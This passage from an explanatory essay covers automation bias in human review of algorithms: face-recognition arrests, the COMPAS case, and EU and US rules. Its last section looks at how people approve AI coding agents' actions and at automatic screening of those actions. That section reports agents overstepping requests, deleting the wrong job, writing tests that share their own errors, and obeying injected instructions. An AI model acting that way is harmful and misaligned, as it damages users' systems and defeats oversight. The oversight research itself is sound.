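5. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official who should have caught the mistake.

The experiments on faces, cockpits and medicine support the third step, although people in them also caught some of the machine's errors. The fourth step is harder to prove because it depends on what governments would have done without the policy. An agency determined to have an algorithm might have bought it anyway. The fifth step resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, which the evidence from policing only partly supports.

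Green would put the burden of proof on government agencies that want to use an algorithm, rather than ban algorithms altogether or let them decide alone. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and show evidence that people can oversee it effectively and that it improves their decisions. It would then publish this justification and wait for public review and approval before using the algorithm. Without good evidence, it could not use the algorithm.

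Few police forces could pass this test today, because they would need to know how often officers catch a wrong face match, and they generally do not record it. They could measure this without risking a wrongful arrest by giving detectives old cases in which the culprit is known, with some wrong matches added.

One reply is that Green holds algorithms to a higher standard than governments hold people. Officials make many mistakes unaided, and in several of the experiments described earlier, people with a machine's advice did better overall than people without it. Delaying a useful system until researchers have tested its oversight also harms the people it would have helped. Green's test would let an agency offer better decisions as evidence for a system, but someone would have to run a study first to show the improvement.

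Another reply is that oversight can improve. In a 2023 article, Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepted that human overseers are often unreliable and proposed designing institutions around distrust of them, for example by making overseers justify their decisions and limiting how long they serve. On this view, a reviewer's failure is a reason to change the reviewer's job as well as to doubt the algorithm. The difference between checking a face against the same face and checking it against phone records suggests that the design of the review matters a great deal.

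People also have reasons other than accuracy to want a human involved. A person can listen to someone who has lost a benefit, explain the decision and make an exception that nobody foresaw. Green also values this discretion. But it is a reason to give officials time with the people they decide about, and a rule that requires only their approval does not give them that time.

### The warnings in *State v. Loomis*

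In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court adopted something close to an advisory-only label for judges. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. It rated Loomis a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison.

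Loomis objected that he could not challenge the scores because the company kept its formula secret. The court upheld the sentence and let judges keep using COMPAS within limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that support the sentence. Reports that contain a score must carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret and that some studies have raised concerns about bias against minority defendants.

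A judge could follow all of this and still give a longer sentence because of the score. The sentencing judge in this case later said that the sentence would have been the same without it. That may be true, but people are bad at judging what they would have decided without a number they had already seen. According to a 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, judges can't tell from the warnings how serious the criticisms of COMPAS are, so they don't know how far to discount its scores.

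The court did not require anyone to measure whether the warnings worked. Researchers could measure this by comparing defendants just above and just below the cut-off for a "high risk" rating. The groups should be nearly identical apart from the rating, so a difference in their average sentences would reflect its influence. If that difference shrank from four months to three after the warnings were introduced, the warnings would have removed about a quarter of the rating's influence.

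Research on risk scores at bail hearings gives a different reason for caution. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied a 2011 Kentucky law that made judges consider a risk score when they set bail. Releases rose only slightly, and judges drifted back towards their old habits. This suggests that some judges disregard a score without any encouragement, though the study did not test warnings. A warning might make these judges ignore useful information, as with drug alerts in a hospital.

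### Alain Vizcay Osorio and the Florence police

Police in Florence, Kentucky, had a policy that a face match was only a lead, but The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that they had arrested four people without independent evidence. That same month, another man went to jail because of a Florence detective's face search.

According to *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN*, in the newsletter Uniting Now (2026), a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence in August 2024 and left when the teller refused. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through face recognition software. The software returned an old police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man.

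Kilmer chose Vizcay Osorio, for reasons the lawsuit does not explain. It alleges that the suspect looked very different from Vizcay Osorio, except that both were Black men with facial hair. Since only one man had tried to cash the cheque, at least one of the two results was wrong. If nothing else favoured either man, each had at most a 50 percent chance of being the culprit.

The magistrate could not make this calculation, because Kilmer wrote in the criminal complaint that he had used "investigatory tools" to identify the suspect and did not mention face recognition. Police arrested Vizcay Osorio in Florida on 9 January and sent him to Kentucky, where he was jailed until his release on bond on 24 January. He was indicted for forgery, so the case passed a further legal check without anyone finding the error. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May after he proved that he had been at work in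 Nebraska.

Vizcay Osorio sued in January 2026. He claims Kilmer did nothing more to verify the match, but Kilmer denies wrongdoing. In November, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case.

The ruling rests on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires arrests and searches to be reasonable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, police ordinarily need a warrant supported by probable cause to meet that requirement. Meredith held that police may not arrest someone based only on an AI system's uncorroborated conclusion. He compared an unverified match to the answer from a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random replies. The comparison understates the accuracy of the software, which does much better than chance, but a magistrate can't judge how much better without knowing that an officer used the software.

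Meredith also criticised the detective's omissions. ID Tech reports that Meredith saw "good reason" to believe Kilmer would not have obtained the warrant if he had fully explained how he reached his conclusion. This part of the ruling could matter in many other cases, because officers often leave face recognition out of their paperwork.

A less clear case of the same problem is before a court in Ohio. After a face search, a detective applied for a search warrant and wrote only that police had "received an identification" from a "Fusion center", an office where police agencies share intelligence. NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a brief supporting the defendant, argues that this was misleading because the detective had been warned that the result was only a lead. If that account is right, the detective received the advisory label but did not include it in the warrant application.

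### What the Florence ruling leaves open

A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case at this stage assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling does not establish that Kilmer broke the law. Vizcay Osorio still has to prove those facts. Meredith also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, a defence that protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. Kilmer could raise it again when the court has more evidence, or ask an appeals court to reverse the decision.

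The ruling also does not make the department's label legally binding. Breaking an internal policy does not by itself violate the Constitution. The limit Meredith described would apply equally to a police force that had never told its officers a match was only a lead. Other federal judges may find his reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

The hardest remaining question is how much corroboration is enough, and Porcha Woodruff's case in Michigan shows why. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that she lost her lawsuit because her lawyer had not shown that the detective lacked probable cause. The detective had a facial recognition match, the victim had picked Woodruff from a lineup, and the detective did not immediately know of anything that ruled her out as an accomplice.

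The two decisions are compatible, because Kilmer allegedly had only a match. But a detective who read both might conclude that holding a lineup is the way to avoid a lawsuit, even though a lineup would protect the detective much better than it would protect an innocent lookalike. Kentucky and Michigan share a federal appeals court, so one decision from it could set a rule for both states.

In 2013 the US Supreme Court accepted that an alert from a trained dog can give police probable cause to search a vehicle, if the dog has proved reliable in controlled tests. If the software improves, a police force might argue that a well-tested algorithm deserves the same treatment. The algorithm would need tests on images as poor as the force's own, with culprits missing from the gallery, and the tests would have to include the human reviewer. An algorithm's error can also take longer to correct. A search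 prompted by a dog usually shows within minutes whether the dog was right, whereas Vizcay Osorio waited four months for prosecutors to drop the charges.

### State laws on face matches

State legislatures can answer some of these questions before a court does. They have chosen different wording, which determines whether a detective could still rely on a match and a lineup:

| Rule | What police may do with a match | Could a match and a lineup be enough for an arrest? |
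|---|---|---|
| Washington (2020) | They may not use it as the sole basis for probable cause | Yes, on the wording of the law |
| Virginia (2022) | They may not use it in a warrant affidavit to establish probable cause | Possibly, if the officer relies on the lineup |
| Maryland (2024) | They may use it only with additional, independently obtained evidence | It depends on whether a court treats the lineup as independent |
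| Detroit's settlement (2024) | They may use it only as a lead and need independent, reliable evidence | No |

Virginia doesn't let the match count towards probable cause at all, so its rule looks stricter than Washington's, but it may lead magistrates to overrate lineups. A magistrate who sees only that a witness picked the suspect won't know that software had already chosen the suspect for looking like the culprit, and will probably think the lineup is stronger evidence than it is. A better rule would give the match no weight but still require the officer to disclose it.

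Maryland's wording comes closest to the protection a lookalike needs, but its usefulness depends on what "independently" means. A lineup held because of the match could qualify if the word means only that police obtained the second piece of evidence in a separate step, but not if it means that the match did not affect the chance of getting that evidence. Maryland also restricts face searches to certain serious crimes and requires prosecutors to tell defendants about the searches, which gives the defence a chance to dispute whether the evidence was independent.

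Other states may follow. A committee in New Jersey has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech. Legislators there could avoid the ambiguity in Maryland's law by adding a sentence to specify that an identification by someone who saw the suspect because of the match does not count as corroboration.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes beyond the US rules by addressing the psychology of the person who decides. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, including many that authorities use in criminal proceedings, asylum cases and education. Companies that develop such systems must enable people to oversee them effectively and "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

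Their main criticism is that the law places the duty on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the two that should have it. The developer must enable awareness of automation bias, but over-reliance happens in the organisation that uses the system, which sets the caseloads, training and rewards that can make people stop checking. That organisation must assign oversight to competent people, but it has no specific duty to address automation bias.

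Making people aware of over-reliance may also not be enough, since explaining it to the students in Skitka's simulator only partly reduced it. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias itself. They also suggest that the technical standards now being developed should refer to current research on the bias, which would let the requirements change as the evidence improves.

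In an earlier opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote, the European Parliament warned that a human in the loop is not a feasible safeguard in every case, and called for safer design and training. The explanatory introduction to the final law does not include that explicit warning.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face against a database without the person's involvement. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate, so the rule may not apply where a mistake would do the most damage.

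Article 14 requires two people to check a match separately, which helps because a reviewer who knows a colleague's answer tends to move towards it. But checking separately doesn't make their errors independent. If each reviewer would accept an innocent lookalike 40 percent of the time and their errors were independent, both would accept the lookalike in 16 percent of cases (0.4 × 0.4). If the same resemblance always fooled both of them, the figure would still be 40 percent. An investigator and two colleagues approved the match with Porcha Woodruff, one more person than Article 14 requires.

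Two reviewers also can't correct a mistake that lies outside the photographs. Both could have correctly confirmed that Jason Vernau was the man in the bank's video without discovering that the bank had sent the wrong clip. A separate provision of the Act addresses this better by barring police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a face search of recorded images. But "solely" raises the same difficulty as in the United States.

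None of these duties applies yet. The EU planned to apply the rules for high-risk uses such as these from August 2026 but has postponed them until 2 December 2027.

### Scores that people nearly always follow

The EU's highest court has considered a case in which the human decision may have been human in name only. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA for more information about how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision.

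In December 2023 the court rejected that defence. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused applicants with low scores in almost all cases. If only the bank's final step counted as the decision, the applicant could lose her legal protection because a bank employee took that step.

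The ruling matters because the court looked at how a credit score affected decisions in practice instead of accepting that a human had made them. It does not ban credit scores. The GDPR permits automated decisions in some circumstances, such as when the person explicitly consents, and usually gives that person the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result. The ruling also does not govern criminal investigations, for which the EU has separate data protection rules.

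That approach could expose officials who approve everything, but how often people follow a machine is an imperfect measure of whether they check it. If a system is wrong in 2 percent of cases, a reviewer who catches every error follows it 98 percent of the time, and one who never looks follows it 100 percent. Even the perfect reviewer has a 13 percent chance of seeing no errors in 100 cases (0.98¹⁰⁰), and so of rejecting nothing. That chance falls below 5 percent only after about 150 cases.

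A regulator could learn more, and sooner, by adding cases with known errors to the reviewer's ordinary work. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags.

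## Does the same thing happen when people approve the work of AI agents?

Software companies have begun to run a test like the airports' on people who supervise AI agents. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, as well as answer questions. Many agents propose an action and wait for a person to click to approve it. This is stricter than a police label because the agent can't act until somebody agrees, but it prevents mistakes only if that person judges the request before clicking.

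### What a person has to know before clicking

Suppose a developer asks an agent to install an old program, and the agent requests permission to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but it runs whatever setup.py contains. The developer would need to know what that is, which other files it could change or delete, whether anyone could undo the damage, and whether the task requires it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, uses this command as an example of a prompt that shows an action without its effects. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the reports. In 80 reports, some of them among those 31, users had let the agent act without asking.

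Reading a command closely is not always enough because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article by the AI company Anthropic about its coding agent, describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a group of shared computers, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An approval prompt containing the deletion command would not have shown the user whose job it was.

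### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This does not by itself mean that they over-rely on the agent, because most requests are probably sound. A user who refuses 30 requests in 1,000 may have stopped every dangerous one or almost none. To find out, a company needs to measure the share of dangerous requests that users approve.

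Anthropic measured how often people refuse a dangerous permission prompt. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

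These testers may have been less careful than people at work. They were not using their own code, they knew somebody was evaluating them, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers, so fatigue might not explain the whole decline. Still, 13.6 percent would be reassuring only if ordinary users were very different from these testers.

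People did better in a simulation reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action allowed 40 percent of those seven. Some of these approvals were reasonable, since the action approved most often was a phone call to confirm a flight. Without that call, the figure falls to 32 percent. Participants read only 18 descriptions, all in plain language, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal, whereas a developer may wait days for a prompt that does.

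Experienced users let AI agents act without approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt them more. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, a website of research notes, Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with about 5 percent for new users. They may have stopped judging each step and started watching for trouble, or they may have interrupted more because they no longer had a prompt to refuse. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, adds that manual approval was the default, so some of the change may simply be people adjusting the settings to their taste.

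Users do object to an agent's results. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 real coding sessions from developers who agreed to share them. The developers interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns and corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in another 45.7 percent. They were mostly objecting to problems that a user can see, whereas a dangerous command may look like any other until it runs.

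Knowing about the dangers does not seem to make people more careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one kind of action, such as running privileged commands or reading secret files, without close review. The figure was 70 percent among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43 percent among those who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents. Careless approval could lead people to discover such problems, so the survey can't show that knowledge makes anyone less careful. But it doesn't support the idea that a warning would help.

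### Missed errors in AI-written code

Developers can also check an agent's work by reading the finished code. Wu and colleagues found that this habit is largely separate from reviewing actions closely before approving them. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent still often approved at least one kind of action without close review.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch errors in code written by an AI agent. Thirty-six participants each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code, a warning similar to an advisory-only label.

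Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

In two other tasks, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the error. Participants who met a hidden error straight after such a failure fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a visible failure makes people alert only briefly. The success rate rose from 28 percent in the first three tasks to 51 percent in the last three. Participants had seen their results in between, so feedback or practice may have helped.

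A label on the code itself has an uncertain effect. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software professionals as they reviewed code. People had written all of the code, but some of it carried a notice that an AI tool had written it. Reviewers looked at the labelled code for longer, up to 60 percent longer when it was complex, but their eye movements did not indicate that they read it more thoroughly. The researchers did not measure whether the extra time led reviewers to find more faults.

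Outside the laboratory, much AI-written code gets no human review. Developers usually submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can examine before adding them to a program. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. Sixty-one percent had no review, and only 16 percent had a review involving a person. This lack of human review may not be specific to AI-written code. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing about 30 percent of the agents' and 31 percent of the humans'.

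*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company as AI came to write most of its code. Each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, but automatic review had expanded from 19 to 84 percent of pull requests and may have caught problems that people missed. Reversals are also a crude measure, because a security hole can go unnoticed for years.

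Researchers disagree about whether AI-written code is worse. Baumann and colleagues found that code written nearly entirely by agents had about 3.8 times as many security weaknesses per line as code written by people. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' accepted pull requests were less likely than people's to introduce a bug, although the difference was statistically reliable in only one of the periods studied. Neither study assigned the work at random, so agents and people may have worked on different kinds of code.

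### Which findings carry over from the police

The rule that people check only when it seems worth the effort predicts that developers will check AI agents' requests less than police check face matches. Detroit's entire police force received 40 possible face matches in 2023, while a developer can face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts in a day. If a careful reading takes 20 seconds and one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the developer spends about five and a half hours reading for each danger found. People also get used to repeated warnings, and the face-matching experiments with rare mismatches support the same prediction. But the testers' decline after 50 prompts is weak evidence about a detective who sees one match a month.

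An agent can also give reasons to approve its request, whereas a face search returns only a face and perhaps a score. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept a chatbot's wrong answers. Anthropic's engineers built an AI model to screen an agent's actions and withheld the agent's explanations from it, so that the explanations couldn't lead the model to a bad decision. In their tests, the model performed worse when it received both those explanations and the results of the agent's earlier actions. People who approve requests usually see the agent's explanations, and none of these studies tested whether hiding them would help.

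Skill probably matters as much as it did for radiologists. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the six beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden errors and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. As agents take on work that their users could not do themselves, more reviewers will be beginners at the work they are reviewing.

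Developers have some advantages over detectives. They can often restore an earlier version of a file, but nobody can give Robert Williams back his 30 hours in custody. They can also run the program to see whether it works. But a test is independent evidence only if it could fail when the code is wrong. If an agent gets a task wrong and then writes its own test, the code and the test may contain the same mistake, much as a lineup can repeat the mistake of a face search. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found developers treating test results as guarantees of correct code.

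### Replacing the click with automatic screening

Anthropic responded to its findings by taking most approvals away from the user. In auto mode, which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, a separate AI model screens any action that could do real damage. If that model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

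Anthropic ran the screening on the same 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers had seen:

| | Screening blocked it | Screening allowed it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The screening caught 89 percent of the commands and missed 116. Requiring the tester's approval as well would have caught six of those, raising the total to 89.6 percent. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the screening's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the testers did worse on the commands that the screening missed than on the rest.

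Real risky actions are harder to catch than planted ones. An earlier version of Anthropic's screening missed 17 percent of 52 risky actions that the company's agents had actually attempted, and blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and the company still recommends human review of high-stakes changes.

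Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes it as a separate agent that makes the final decision on borderline actions. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from another company, instructions hidden in material that Codex read led it to take harmful actions in 19 percent of attempts without Auto-review and 6 percent with it. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and OpenAI has since updated the feature, but the comparison between Codex with and without Auto-review is still informative.

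### Limiting access and asking less often

A company can also restrict what an agent can reach. In a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer, a destructive command can't affect anything outside, even if nobody notices it. The drawbacks, according to Anthropic, are that somebody has to configure each new ability and that tasks requiring the internet break the isolation. Fifty-three percent of developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues restricted their agents' access. Developers who gave agents more freedom were no more likely to use such safeguards.

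Another approach is to ask people only about steps with serious consequences. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the agent write code without asking but checks its reviews of colleagues' work himself. Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 percent of its permission requests. But they may reject a plan because they want something different, rather than because they have spotted a danger.

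Yan's simulation is a more direct test, and neither of its two alternatives to approving every action helped people block more of the excessive ones. For one group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and asked people about the other ten, including all seven excessive ones. This group blocked 54 percent of those seven, no better than the 60 percent blocked by people who had to approve everything. Another group set their own rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They received 40 percent fewer prompts but blocked only 40 percent of the excessive actions, mostly because they chose "ask me" and then approved the actions when asked.

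A day of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter, so fewer prompts could still help people who work with agents for hours. But Anthropic's testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.
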